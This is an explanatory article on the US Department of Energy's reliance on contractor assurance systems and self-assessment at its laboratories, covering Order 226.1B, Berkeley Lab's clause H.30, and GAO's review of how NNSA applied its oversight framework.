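# Contractor assurance systems and the Department of Energy's reliance on laboratory self-assessment

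## How the Department of Energy runs its laboratories through contractors

Companies, universities and consortia run sites for the US Department of Energy (DOE). Since 2005, DOE has required these contractors to have a contractor assurance system (CAS), a set of processes for finding, reporting and correcting their own problems and for giving DOE evidence that work at their sites is safe, secure and compliant. DOE officials also use this information when deciding how much checking to do themselves, so the government's supervision of a contractor depends partly on the contractor's account of its own performance.

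The Department of Energy (DOE) owns weapons laboratories, production plants, research laboratories and contaminated sites left over from the Cold War, but it employs few of the people who work at them. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, DOE is the largest civilian contracting agency in the federal government and spends about 90 percent of its appropriations on contracts. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2012) reports that DOE has about 40 sites and that contractors and subcontractors handle day-to-day operations at most of the facilities on them.

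### Who owns, runs and pays

The Department of Energy usually runs its laboratories through management and operating (M&O) contracts. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015) defines an M&O contract as one under which a contractor operates, maintains or supports a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government owns or controls the establishment, which mainly serves the agency's own programs. The report notes that federal procurement rules treat this as a special relationship, involving long-term work that takes a great deal of expertise and depends on continuity of operations and staff. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for instance, the government owns the laboratory, while Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC runs it and employs its physicists and technicians.

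The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semiautonomous part of DOE that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, had more than 34,000 contractor employees at its eight sites in September 2014. It had about 1,600 federal employees across headquarters and the field, or roughly one for every 21 contractor employees. DOE's Office of Environmental Management (EM), which cleans up contaminated nuclear sites, spends about 95 percent of its $8 billion annual budget on contracting, according to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026).

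DOE reimburses an M&O contractor for all the allowable costs of running the site. The contractor can also earn a fee, part of it fixed and part, called the award fee, dependent on how DOE rates the year's performance. At NNSA's sites, a good rating can earn the contractor extra years on the contract as well. Because the government generally carries the risk of an overrun under cost reimbursement, the fee and the extensions are the main things a contractor stands to gain or lose through its performance.

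Three sets of federal officials deal with the contractor. Staff at the field office (called a "site office" in older documents and at some laboratories) work at or near the site and oversee the contractor day to day, especially on safety, security and business operations. The contracting officer has the authority to change and enforce the contract. Headquarters program offices such as NNSA and EM set the mission, and on safety they are supposed to oversee the field offices more than the contractors.

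Federal safety laws and regulations bind a contractor directly, but DOE's internal rules, called directives, apply through the contract. When DOE issues an order on oversight, the contracting officer has to write the order's contractor requirements into each affected contract. If DOE cancels an order, the old requirements stay in force at a site until someone modifies the contract there. Two laboratories can therefore be working under different versions of the same order.

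### Owner, customer and safety overseer

DOE generally regulates the safety of its own nuclear facilities, whereas most hazardous industries in the United States answer to a regulator that has no stake in their output. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial nuclear power plants but does not need their electricity, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) generally regulates worker safety at commercial plants but does not buy their products. NRC does regulate several DOE nuclear facilities, and OSHA covers worker safety at DOE sites with no nuclear functions. At a weapons laboratory, however, DOE owns the buildings, orders and pays for the work, and decides whether the contractor is doing it safely.

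The strain is most visible in the field office, where the officials who decide whether a safety problem needs a formal response from the contractor are also answerable for costs and deadlines. A formal response takes time and money. In September 2012 testimony, GAO warned that officials' responsibility for costs and deadlines might influence their safety decisions. This could happen without bad faith, because an official with a late project and a borderline finding has a reason to call the finding minor.

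Several bodies outside this chain of command also review DOE's work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency created by Congress, reviews safety at DOE's defense nuclear facilities and makes recommendations to the department. GAO examines DOE's programs and spending for congressional committees, and has kept the department's contract management on its list of high-risk areas since 1990. The Inspector General, who is part of DOE but independent of its managers, audits and investigates both federal officials and contractors. All three can embarrass the department, sometimes badly, but none of them licenses DOE facilities the way NRC licenses reactors.

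### Three kinds of checking in one laser laboratory

In July 2004, a laser accident at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico partially blinded an undergraduate student who was not wearing the required eye protection. Laser safety is a useful example of how DOE's different kinds of checks are supposed to work together, because the hazard is ordinary and the rule is easy to understand.

Self-assessment is the contractor's planned review of its own work against requirements. In a laser room, for example, the contractor's safety staff might visit on a set schedule, check that people are wearing the right goggles, test the switch that cuts the beam when the door opens, and review the training records. If a worker's training has lapsed, the staff log it as an issue and assign someone to fix it.

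Line oversight is checking by the DOE officials who are also responsible for getting the work done, which in practice mostly means the field office. An inspector from that office could walk into the laser room and look, or stay at a desk and read the contractor's accident reports and self-assessments. NNSA calls the visit "transaction-based" oversight and the reading "systems-based" oversight. If the contractor's reviewers overlooked the missing goggles, an inspector who reads only the contractor's paperwork will almost certainly miss them too, though one who visits the room may notice them.

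Independent oversight is checking by a DOE office with no responsibility for the work, mainly the Office of Enterprise Assessments (EA) at headquarters. In its current order on independent oversight, the Department of Energy (2026) directs EA to evaluate line oversight and contractor assurance systems as well as safety and security themselves. For example, EA's assessors can examine a laser room and also ask why the field office did not catch a problem there first. DOE does not count a support group that reports directly to line managers as independent, however expert its members are.

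### The policy from 2005 to 2022

DOE proposed relying on contractors' own information a few years before the rules made this binding. According to GAO, DOE proposed in an internal memorandum of April 2002 to shift its oversight away from compliance with departmental orders and toward contractors' management information. A year later, in a draft oversight policy, the Department of Energy (2003) described self-assessment, by both federal offices and contractors, as the "keystone". Federal line managers would check whether the self-assessments were valid, and independent reviewers would provide a further check.

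In June 2005 DOE adopted Policy 226.1, which set out broad expectations, and that September it issued Order 226.1, which contained the requirements for carrying them out. The order required contractors to have an assurance system, alongside federal checks by the field office, headquarters line managers and independent overseers (Department of Energy, 2005). It covered areas from safety and security to emergency management and business operations. Headquarters had to approve each contractor's description of its system at the outset and again every year, unless it delegated approval to the field.

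The 2005 order had two motives that were in tension. One was the wish, visible in the 2002 memorandum, to spend less effort on checking compliance with individual rules. The other was to improve federal oversight in response to the Safety Board's 2004 recommendation on complex, high-hazard nuclear operations. DOE sent the order to the Board to fulfil a commitment in its plan for answering that recommendation. An assurance system can serve either purpose, because federal staff can use it to inform their own checks or as a reason to check less.

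Order 226.1A, the July 2007 revision, made mostly minor administrative changes but tightened some requirements for federal staff. The Department of Energy (2007) removed business operations from the order's stated scope, although the term remained in the definitions. It made the heads of field offices responsible for approving contractors' descriptions of their assurance systems. It also required field offices and headquarters to write oversight plans and annual assessment schedules, so that there would be a record of what federal staff intended to check.

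The larger change came in 2011 and grew out of a campaign against what DOE's leaders saw as excessive rules. In March 2010 the Deputy Secretary of Energy announced a reform meant to let contractors tailor their safety and security programs "without excessive federal oversight or overly prescriptive departmental requirements". The Department of Energy's *Project Management Plan DOE 2010 Safety and Security Reform* (2010) insisted that the streamlining would make requirements clearer without lowering the department's standards. By GAO's count, the reform cut the number of safety directives from 80 to 42. In one revision, DOE removed one of the two categories of accident that had triggered a federally led investigation and left contractors to investigate the accidents that no longer qualified. GAO criticized DOE for not determining how much the old requirements cost or how they affected productivity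 before it began removing them.

NNSA acted first, issuing policy letter NAP-21 in February 2011. Its officials were to rely more on contractors' assurance systems where appropriate and to concentrate scarce federal staff on the riskiest work and the weakest contractors. NNSA expected that it could become smaller as a result. But its oversight of nuclear safety and security was to remain hands-on however good a contractor's system became.

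On April 25, 2011, the Department of Energy (2011) issued Order 226.1B, which applied to the whole department. The department tied the amount of federal oversight to the hazards of the work and to the maturity and performance of the contractor's own systems, and asked for extra emphasis on activities where a failure could have severe consequences. Officials could now cite the order to justify checking less often when the contractor was well run and the hazard was modest.

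Some of the loosening is visible only by comparing the successive orders. The 2005 and 2007 versions required contracting officers to put DOE's contractor requirements into contracts "without modification"; from 2011 they could substitute equivalent industry standards or contract clauses. By then, DOE had also dropped the yearly re-approval required in 2005. A field office approved the contractor's initial description of its system, and after that the contractor only had to give notice before making significant changes. DOE also shortened the list of components that every contractor's system had to contain, but kept a core of required elements.

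In August 2016 DOE replaced the policy above the order with its *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2016), or P 226.2. The new policy extended assurance systems to business and financial matters, which the order had stopped covering in 2007. It also stated more plainly than before that the systems "enable DOE to determine the necessary level of Federal oversight", and it discussed at some length trust and productive relationships between federal staff, contractors and the contractors' parent companies.

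DOE wrote Order 226.1B under an earlier oversight policy and did not update it to refer to the 2016 policy until May 3, 2022, almost six years after the new policy took effect. In what it classed as an administrative change, DOE also added business and financial systems to the order's scope and to the contractor's duties, and named EA as the office responsible for independent oversight, replacing an office that DOE had split up in 2014. It did not change the 2011 language on adjusting oversight to the contractor's systems. GAO was still auditing DOE against this version in August 2026, though DOE has been rewriting other parts of its oversight rules since 2025.

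### When the overseer relies on the overseen

None of these revisions settles when DOE can safely rely on information from the contractors it oversees.

NNSA has one federal employee for every 21 contractor employees, so it cannot inspect everything and has to rely on contractors' self-assessment to some degree. The people who run a plutonium facility every day also usually know more about its weak points than a visitor does. A contractor that looks hard for its own faults will find more of them, and sooner, than any inspectorate of a realistic size. NNSA officials and contractors have compared this approach to quality assurance in private industry, and the contractor at NNSA's Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear weapon parts, modeled its system on its parent company's.

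Contractors have a financial stake in how they assess themselves. NNSA's handbook for the 2013 performance ratings told officials to consider contractors' self-assessments, and those ratings helped determine the fee. A contractor that reports its failings candidly therefore gives DOE evidence it could use to reduce that fee. Whether candor actually costs contractors money depends on how DOE treats problems they find themselves compared with problems others find first.

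DOE is supposed to check less where a contractor's system works well, but the only convincing way to learn whether it works well is to check the same work separately and compare the results. That takes federal staff with time and technical knowledge, and the policy was meant to reduce the need for such staff. Field office officials told GAO before its 2015 report that they might not have enough of these staff in the future, and that they could rely too heavily on contractors' information without being able to judge whether it was good enough. In 2022 the Safety Board reported that DOE was using such information without sufficient, documented justification for treating it as reliable.

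## What a contractor assurance system must do

Contractors design and run their own assurance systems within limits that the Department of Energy (DOE) sets. DOE lists its minimum requirements in the Contractor Requirements Document, a three-page attachment to Order 226.1B. A contractor must make particular managers responsible for assurance and must produce evidence for its own executives as well as for DOE. The system must also cover subcontractors' work, so if a roofing firm on the site ignores fall protection, the contractor is supposed to find out.

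DOE leaves most of the detail to the contractor. The attachment sets no deadline for fixing a problem and no scale for grading its severity. The contractor settles such things in its own procedures. The initial description it submits to DOE must define the system's processes, key activities and accountabilities, but two contractors can meet that requirement with quite different systems.

### The six required elements

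Every system must include self-assessment, feedback and improvement, issues management, metrics, communication to the contracting officer, and a method for validating the system. The Department of Energy kept all six requirements when it wrote a separate order for its nuclear energy facilities in August 2025.

For self-assessment, a contractor decides what to examine each year based on its contract requirements and a ranking of its risks, then sends people to look. They may find a missing guard on a machine or a procedure that no longer matches the equipment. DOE requires the program to be "rigorous, risk-informed, and credible" and to cover work where a failure could have severe consequences. But the contractor picks both the topics and the reviewers, and it can pick badly. Reviewers who work in an area every day may no longer notice its problems, and a schedule full of easy topics looks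 as busy as a demanding one. A report with no findings could mean that the work is in good order or that nobody looked very hard.

Workers notice problems that scheduled reviews aren't designed to find, so DOE also requires ways for them to report concerns. Its examples include employee concerns programs, telephone hotlines, suggestion forms and input from unions. Contractors must also run lessons-learned programs to share what went wrong and what helped. Together, these measures should improve work planning and help people recognize hazards earlier. A hotline is of little use if workers expect to be punished for calling it. A lessons-learned program can fail less visibly, such as when everyone confirms having read an emailed bulletin about an accident at another site but nobody changes the procedure.

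Findings from all these channels go into the issues management system, where the contractor records each problem, grades it, corrects it and looks for patterns. *Elements of a Contractor Assurance System* (Energy Facility Contractors Group, 2010), written by a working group from the contractors' own association, describes this as turning feedback into issues that managers rank by risk. The contractor then assigns people and money to the corrective actions and manages them until they are complete. At each step, staff may make mistakes such as leaving a problem out of the system, grading it too low, correcting only the symptom, or closing the issue before there has been time to tell whether the correction worked.

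Metrics are supposed to reveal a decline that no single issue would. The contractor sets targets, tracks its results against them, and compares its key functions with those of other DOE contractors, industry and research institutions. The Energy Facility Contractors Group recommends tracking leading indicators alongside outcomes. An injury rate is an outcome, for example, while a growing backlog of maintenance on safety equipment might give warning before anyone is hurt. But people can improve any such number without improving the work. If managers watch the count of overdue corrective actions, staff can lower it by finishing the actions or by closing them before the work is done, and the count won't show which they did. Comparisons between sites can also mislead, since a laboratory that records every near miss will look worse than one that records few.

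The contractor must report results to DOE's contracting officer through "timely and appropriate" communication, including electronic access to assurance information. On request, it must also analyze and compile its results, for instance when DOE is rating its performance. But an official with access to a database of several thousand issues still depends heavily on the contractor's summary to know which ones matter. Within the contractor, findings must also reach senior managers with enough technical detail for them to act, and an unwelcome finding can lose some urgency each time someone condenses it.

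A contractor validates the rest of its assurance system by reviewing completed assessments, closed issues and outsiders' findings to judge whether the system is catching problems and whether the corrections last. Confirming that people held the scheduled assessments and filled in the forms is much easier, but it doesn't show whether the system works. DOE does not specify who must do the validation, so the office that runs the system may end up judging it.

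### One issue from discovery to closure

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of an assurance system work together. A laboratory keeps liquid nitrogen in a basement room. If it leaks, the nitrogen turns to gas and displaces the air, and a person in the room can pass out with almost no warning, so the room has a wall alarm that sounds when the oxygen level drops. During a scheduled self-assessment, a safety engineer sees from the alarm's sticker that it was last calibrated fourteen months ago, although the laboratory's own rule requires calibration every twelve months.

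The engineer logs the issue the same day. Order 226.1B requires the contractor to record deficiencies in a system that allows timely reporting, and to take compensatory action where needed. The laboratory lends a portable oxygen monitor to anyone entering the room until a technician can test the alarm.

Next, a manager has to grade the issue. The manager could treat it as a clerical lapse, because the sticker is two months out of date and the alarm very probably works. It could also be a serious failure, because nobody noticed for two months that a device protecting people from suffocation was in an unknown condition. DOE requires the contractor to grade by "risk and priority and other appropriate factors" but lets the contractor set the number of levels and the thresholds. Suppose this manager puts the issue in the higher category.

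A small team now looks for the cause. The technicians had done every job on their list, which didn't include the alarm. A subcontractor had installed it while renovating the room, and nobody had entered it in the database that generates calibration orders. The team then checks other renovated rooms and finds three more alarms missing from the database, including one that isn't working. Safety specialists call this search an extent-of-condition review. The DOE order does not mention it by name, but the Energy Facility Contractors Group recommends it for priority issues.

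Calibrating or replacing the four alarms would deal with the immediate danger, but for an issue in the higher category the contractor must also address the cause and prevent a recurrence. The laboratory changes its handover procedure so that nobody may accept a renovated room until the maintenance department confirms that the safety equipment is in the database. It assigns responsibility for the change and sets a due date.

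The issue stays open after the new procedure takes effect. Six months later, a trained reviewer picks five recently renovated rooms and compares the equipment on the walls with the entries in the database. Everything matches, so the laboratory files the cause analysis, the plan and the result of the review, and closes the issue. If the reviewer had found another unlisted alarm, the laboratory would have had to reconsider the cause. DOE requires "trained and qualified personnel" for this effectiveness review but does not require them to be independent of the people who devised the correction.

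### What depends on the first grade

Most of what the laboratory did about the alarm depended on the manager's decision to put it in the higher category. DOE requires a thorough cause analysis, corrective actions aimed at the cause, an effectiveness review and documentation of all three only for what the order calls "higher significance findings". The contractor must record and grade any other issue and make sure that someone evaluates and corrects it in reasonable time. If the manager had called the alarm a clerical lapse, a technician could have calibrated it and the laboratory could have closed the issue by that evening, in full compliance with the order. The laboratory would not have entered the other three alarms in the database.

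This is awkward because the contractor chooses the grade when it knows least about the problem. The strongest evidence that the alarm problem was serious was the dead alarm in another building, which turned up only because the manager had already decided to treat the problem as serious. If a grade is too low, the error tends to go uncorrected because nobody does the investigation that would have revealed it, whereas a grade that is too high takes up some staff time and is soon noticed.

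A contractor has to grade its issues by significance. A large laboratory that convened a team over every missing signature would have little time left for problems that could hurt someone, and its staff might stop reporting small things if each report led to weeks of work. DOE also grades the findings of its own line managers, and requires cause analysis and effectiveness reviews only for those of high significance. The greater concern is that contractors grade their own issues and have reasons to avoid a serious grade, which brings work and leaves a record that DOE can read when it decides the contractor's fee. Outside reviewers have found contractors misgrading issues and closing them badly, but it is hard to tell from the database whether a low grade was given in haste, in ignorance or to avoid trouble.

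The order gives contractors a second chance to catch a deficiency that was graded too low. They must capture deficiencies "individually and collectively", so a string of minor entries about uncalibrated equipment in renovated rooms could expose the gap in the database even if nobody thought any one of them important. This requires someone to read across the entries, and the staff who wrote them to have described similar problems in similar terms. If one alarm is filed under "maintenance" and another under "construction", the pattern is easy to miss.

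The DOE order requires contractors to report issues and trends to senior management so that they can correct a bad trend before it becomes a significant issue. Somewhat confusingly, the order lists this duty as the last step for handling higher-significance findings, where it does not fit grammatically. A contractor that applied it only to those findings would defeat its purpose of correcting problems while they are still small.

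### What outside audits can count for

The order allows a contractor to use third-party audits, peer reviews, independent assessments and external certification as part of its validation, "to complement, but not replace, internal assurance systems".

Suppose a laboratory holds a certificate under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. An accredited auditor has visited, sampled its practices and concluded that its management system meets the standard. The laboratory can offer the certificate as evidence that its environmental assurance works, but it cannot use the certificate to replace its own environmental self-assessments.

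DOE gives no reason in the order, but some are fairly obvious. An outside auditor visits for a few days and checks a sample, and would have found the oxygen alarm in the basement only by happening to choose that room. A general standard also omits much of what a particular DOE contract requires. And if a contractor could hand the job over, it would have less reason to keep people on site who look for the next problem.

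The rule limits what outside audits can do for a contractor but does not require them. DOE says that a contractor "may" use them. A contractor that relies only on internal validation, with one group of employees reviewing another's work, therefore appears to satisfy the order. Such a contractor is scrutinized from outside mainly by DOE, whose line managers must assess the assurance system whether or not the contractor has invited other reviewers.

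### The assurance clause at Berkeley Lab

Some laboratories work under a text other than Order 226.1B. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California for DOE's Office of Science. The university's *DOE Directives/List B*, which lists the DOE directives in its contract as of August 2025, does not include Order 226.1B, and neither did the 2021 list. Berkeley Lab's contract has an equivalent clause, H.30, instead, as DOE permits.

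The clause predates Order 226.1B. According to DOE Office of Science's *Contractor Assurance Systems*, a team of federal and contractor staff began work in July 2009 and drafted a clause that DOE planned to have in all the office's laboratory contracts by January 2010. UC National Laboratories' *Modifications for LBNL contract* shows that the clause was added to Berkeley Lab's contract in June 2010, ten months before DOE issued the order. DOE has since used matching language in *Section H* of a solicitation for the contract to run the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia. The contract for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory in Illinois, included Order 226.1B until August 19, 2025.

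The text of clause H.30 in force at Berkeley Lab is dated September 2017. UC National Laboratories lists changes to the contract through July 22, 2026, and no entry since 2017 mentions the clause. The University of California's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* added a clause about a funding program on July 21, 2026, and left all other terms unchanged. The contract runs until May 2030.

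The clause requires the University of California to build a system with ten attributes. Many match the order closely, sometimes word for word, but a few do not.

| Subject | Order 226.1B | Clause H.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | Managers with assigned responsibilities | The contractor's board of directors or an equivalent body |
| Description of the system | DOE approves the first version | The same |
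| Changes to the system | Notice to DOE before significant changes | The same |
| Validation | Required; outside audits may complement internal assurance but not replace it | Required; outside audits and certification may be used |
| Self-assessment | Must cover potentially high-consequence work | Must include nationally recognized experts and independent studies of risk and vulnerability |
| Issues and trends | Recording and grading of issues, with extra steps for higher-significance findings | Correction of bad trends before they become significant issues |
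| Links to other management systems | Not among the six elements | Required, including with DOE's safety management system |
| Metrics | Targets and benchmarking | The same, with metrics that lead to cost-effective performance |
| Feedback and improvement | Worker feedback channels and lessons learned | Required, with no channels specified |
| Implementation plan | If needed | If needed |
| Communication to the contracting officer | Timely, with electronic access | The same |

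The order lets a contractor keep its self-assessments entirely in-house, but H.30 requires the University of California to bring in nationally recognized experts and other independent reviewers. They could spot a weakness that everyone at the laboratory has come to accept, though the university chooses which experts to invite and what to show them.

H.30 requires much less after someone finds a problem. It does not require the laboratory to grade issues, analyze causes or check that a correction worked. Under that clause alone, the laboratory in the invented case could have calibrated its alarm and done nothing more, whatever grade it had given the issue. Other directives in Berkeley Lab's contract fill some of the gap, including orders on quality assurance, reporting accidents and other occurrences, employee concerns, and learning from operating experience. A research laboratory may also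 need fewer of these requirements than a plutonium plant. Still, H.30 takes the place of Order 226.1B without including the steps that the order treats as the minimum for a serious finding.

H.30 also lacks the words "complement, but not replace." H.29 lists third-party certification, along with self-assessment and independent oversight, as the "primary means" of judging how the laboratory runs its operations, so a certificate counts for more at Berkeley Lab than it would under the order. It still could not replace self-assessment, because H.30 requires that separately.

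### How Berkeley Lab organizes the work

Berkeley Lab does more about its serious issues than H.30 requires. Under its *University of California Contractor Assurance System Description for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory* (2023), a significant issue calls for root cause analysis, an extent-of-condition review, a formal corrective action plan, and verification that the correction works and will last. The laboratory handles issues according to their risk, so the first grading decision matters there as well.

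Day-to-day checking starts with the managers and staff who do the work, and an assurance office coordinates it. The office, which Berkeley Lab's *Lines of Service* now calls the Institutional Contractor Assurance Office, usually starts drafting the next fiscal year's assessment schedule in midsummer. It draws on DOE's latest findings, the university's own reviews, comments from outside bodies and a survey of risks, and tries to cover the important areas without having two groups inspect the same thing. It also tracks corrective actions, compiles metrics, circulates lessons learned and runs the employee concerns program. Anonymous reports go to the assurance office and the university president's office at the same time, which makes it harder for anyone at the laboratory to withhold one.

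Berkeley Lab distinguishes self-assessments from independent assessments, but it uses "independent" more loosely than DOE does. It counts inspections by DOE or a state regulator as independent, and also reviews by laboratory employees from outside the area under review. An engineer from another division may well notice problems that people in the area have missed, but still works for the same laboratory director. The head of the assurance office also reports to the director, and indirectly to the university's vice president for national laboratories.

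Internal audit has stronger protection. Its director reports to the laboratory director on administrative matters but to the university's chief compliance and audit officer on audit work. That officer reports to the Regents, the university's governing board, who have independent authority to appoint or dismiss the internal audit director. The laboratory director chairs the committee that reviews the draft audit plan each year, but a committee of the Regents and DOE's contracting officer must then approve the plan.

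Peer review at Berkeley Lab mostly covers science. Committees of outside experts examine the scientific divisions, the major research facilities and large construction projects, while university staff observe. For business and operations, the university relies more on a Contractor Assurance Council of its own senior managers and experienced outsiders. The council meets quarterly to review the laboratory's main operational risks, its performance measures and the quality of its assessments. A separate advisory board of up to 15 leaders from academia, industry and government meets twice a year and advises the university's president on matters including whether the assurance functions are effective. The laboratory director is a member of this board.

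Under H.30, the contractor's board of directors is supposed to execute the assurance system. The University of California's *Contract Clauses*, a 2021 copy of the contract, defines "Board of Directors" in that clause as the assurance council, not the Regents. This is sensible in one respect, because a council that deals only with the laboratory can go into far more detail than a board responsible for an entire university system. But the vice president for national laboratories chairs the council, and that official's office also negotiates the laboratory's fee and contract extensions with DOE. The people at the university who lead the questioning of the laboratory's performance therefore have an interest in how good that performance looks to the government.

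Berkeley Lab has published a table matching each attribute in H.30 to the part of its system description that satisfies it, and says the system conforms to all of them. The table cites the same section, on planning and carrying out assessments, for both self-assessment and the separate duty to verify that the assurance system works. The laboratory has other checks that could verify the system, especially internal audit, but by its own account of how it complies, it uses its assessments to check a system that includes those same assessments.

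## How DOE decides how far to rely on a contractor's self-assessment

Berkeley Lab says that its assurance system satisfies its contract. Federal officials have to decide how much of the information from such a system to trust and how much to gather themselves. Order 226.1B covers this in a second set of requirements, which are for DOE's own staff and apply even at laboratories whose contracts use a different assurance clause.

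### What the order requires of federal staff

The Department of Energy requires its line managers to judge each contractor using operational awareness, their own assessments of facilities and programs, and assessments of the contractor's assurance system.

Operational awareness is day-to-day oversight. In a directive on line oversight, NNSA (2008) described field office staff talking to the contractor's employees daily, meeting with them regularly and routinely watching them work. Assessments are more formal. For example, two fire engineers from the field office might spend a week comparing a laboratory's sprinklers and alarm records with DOE's requirements. When officials assess the assurance system itself, they want to know whether the contractor would have found and fixed a blocked sprinkler without them.

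Under the DOE order, officials may vary the "level and/or mix" of oversight according to the hazards and to the maturity and performance of the contractor's programs and management systems, which is usually called tailoring. A later paragraph in the same list requires them to tailor oversight to the effectiveness of the assurance system, the hazards and the risk. A field office that kept inspecting a well-run, low-hazard activity as often as before would therefore comply with the first paragraph but perhaps not the second.

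DOE does not specify in the order how good a contractor's assurance system must be before officials may check less, or how much less they may check. The head of the field office must assess how well the system works, but DOE does not say how often.

Other duties should help DOE judge how far to rely on a contractor's self-assessment. Every DOE organization involved must keep enough technical capability and knowledge of the site to evaluate the contractor. Headquarters offices review contractors' work only as much as needed to judge the field office's oversight. Central Technical Authorities, senior officials responsible for nuclear safety, must periodically review whether DOE has enough qualified people for that work. The Office of Enterprise Assessments can use criteria in DOE's *Federal Line Management Oversight* (2025) to test whether headquarters has kept up its expertise.

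### Minimum checks at nuclear facilities

DOE expects its own staff to keep checking its nuclear facilities, of which there were about 194 in 2014, however good a contractor's assurance system (CAS) is. In its guide to overseeing these facilities, the Department of Energy (2014) recommends that field offices carry out a baseline program of checks whatever the contractor's record, and add more where they see a need. The guide is not binding, but DOE notes in it that other directives require federal managers to confirm that nuclear safety controls work "regardless of the strength of a CAS".

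NNSA set specific intervals in its 2008 directive, which GAO still listed among the agency's key oversight policies in 2015. Every year, each site office had to do enough checks to tell whether the contractor was keeping to its technical safety requirements, the operating limits for a nuclear facility. Site offices were also to assess:

- each safety-class system, meaning equipment that protects the public, at least every three years;
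- each safety-significant system, which mainly protects workers, at least every five years;
- each safety management program, such as radiation protection, at least every five years.

Federal staff could check a sample of systems when several were alike. NNSA required them to watch the work or examine specific work products, so they could not rely on the contractor's summaries alone.

These minimums were less demanding than they look, because NNSA let site offices count the contractor's own assessments if federal staff took part or observed, and recorded how well the contractor had done them. An inspector will learn more by following the contractor's team around a ventilation system than by reading the team's report, but the contractor may still decide where the team looks. Headquarters could also lengthen some intervals between assessments. In an order on nuclear maintenance, the Department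 of Energy (2010) required an assessment of each maintenance program at least every three years, unless a senior headquarters official directed a longer gap.

A pump or fan can fail during the three years between federal visits. If a part fails a month after a visit, DOE will probably depend on the contractor to notice.

### The clause that lets the government change its mind

Under Clause H.30 of the Department of Energy's Berkeley Lab contract, *Contract No. DE-AC02-05CH11231*, the government "may revise its level and/or mix of oversight" when the contracting officer determines that the assurance system "is or is not operating ...".

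If the contracting officer learns that the laboratory has closed a dozen electrical safety issues without fixing them, DOE can inspect more often without renegotiating the contract. If later checks show that the laboratory is fixing its problems properly, DOE can reduce the inspections again. The word "may" leaves the choice to the government, so even a contractor with an excellent system has no right under the clause to fewer inspections.

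The clause does not define effective operation or require the contracting officer to reassess it at set times. It also omits hazard, which is one of the main factors in Order 226.1B. A contracting officer will often need the field office's technical staff to say whether the system is working, so the clause's usefulness depends on how well those staff know the site.

### NNSA's three-part test

From February 2011 to August 2016, NNSA's policy letter on oversight, *NAP-21, Transformational Governance and Oversight* (2011), set out a more detailed procedure for the weapons laboratories and plants. According to GAO, officials were to assess three things about each activity before deciding how to oversee it.

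1. **Risk.** Officials estimated how likely it was that something would go wrong and set back the site's mission or harm people or the environment.
2. **Past performance.** They looked at the contractor's record in that particular activity, since a contractor may be good at construction and poor at security.
3. **Maturity of the assurance system.** They decided how much confidence to place in the contractor's information and in its ability to find and correct its own weaknesses. NNSA listed five elements that a system should have, which largely overlapped with those in Order 226.1B.

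The answers determined whether oversight of the activity would be mostly transaction-based (direct checks), mostly systems-based (reliance on the contractor's data), or somewhere in between. Oversight of certain high-risk activities, such as nuclear safety and security, was to stay transaction-based regardless of the answers.

NNSA did not provide a formula for combining the three assessments, but its Nevada field office devised one. The office scored each activity for safety, security, mission and cost, then took account of the contractor's past ratings and the maturity of its assurance system. The office used the combined score to plan both the contractor's self-assessments and its own checks for the year. The contractors' association called this a leading practice.

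### Two activities at one laboratory

An invented laboratory with a purchasing department and a plutonium facility shows how the test would work.

The field office considers purchasing low-risk, because a mistake there would waste money but probably not hurt anyone. Auditors have found little wrong for three years. To judge the assurance system, federal staff randomly select 40 purchases that the contractor's reviewers have passed and check the files again. They find nothing wrong and rate the system mature. The next year, they mostly read the contractor's quarterly reports on purchasing and spend their time on other areas.

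In the plutonium facility, workers handle the metal inside sealed glove boxes. The contractor has a good record there and careful reviewers, but a torn glove could let a worker inhale plutonium, and a fire could carry it out of the building. Because this is a nuclear operation, federal inspectors must keep going into the rooms to watch the work and check the ventilation, even if they think well of the contractor's system. Their opinion of the system may help them decide which room to visit first.

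Now suppose that six of the 40 purchases had lacked the required competing bids and the contractor's reviewers had missed this. Purchasing would still be low-risk, but the field office should lower its rating of the system and check more files itself until the contractor's reviewers improve. Federal staff who read only the quarterly reports would have seen the same favorable results in both cases.

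### What GAO found at NNSA

Between February 2013 and May 2015, GAO examined how NNSA was applying the framework. Members of a House committee had asked for the audit after intruders broke into the Y-12 weapons plant in 2012 and NNSA extended two contracts that year even though the contractors' recommended ratings were too low to qualify. At the time, seven NNSA field offices oversaw seven M&O contractors at eight sites. GAO surveyed all seven offices in spring 2014, visited four sites, interviewed federal and contractor staff, and compared the offices' procedures with NNSA's policy.

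NNSA had told the field offices to judge the maturity of assurance systems without telling them how. Headquarters had some guidance on assessing risk in safety, security and large construction projects, but GAO found none on assessing maturity or past performance. NNSA had issued its policy letter with placeholders for missing chapters. One of those chapters was supposed to explain how officials would evaluate contractors' performance, but nearly four years later NNSA still had no timetable for writing it. Officials attributed the delays partly to reorganizations and to a 15-month period under three acting administrators.

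Field offices wrote their own procedures for judging the maturity of a contractor's assurance system, and these differed a good deal. Five of the seven offices said their procedures were complete, but two of those five had only flowcharts or general descriptions with no rating scale, and the other three used different scales. The Livermore office rated every attribute that NNSA expected a system to have. The Los Alamos office replaced one of them, learning from operating experience, with "alignment with laboratory goals". One of the two offices without complete procedures relied on the contractor to rate the maturity of its own system.

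Some variety was reasonable, since a plant that makes electronic parts does not need the same oversight as one that handles uranium. But headquarters could not easily tell whether a high rating meant the same thing at different sites. GAO did not judge the quality of the offices' procedures, largely because neither DOE nor NNSA had given the offices specific directions to compare the procedures with.

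For its survey, GAO supplied its own maturity scale, based on interviews at two sites and a scale from the Capability Maturity Model Integration Institute. The table shows how many of the seven field offices gave each answer.

| Activity | Relied more on contractor's systems | About equal | Relied more on direct checks | Rated contractor's system highly mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business operations | 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
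| Infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Emergency management | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Mission work | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Environment, safety and health | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Safeguards and security | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
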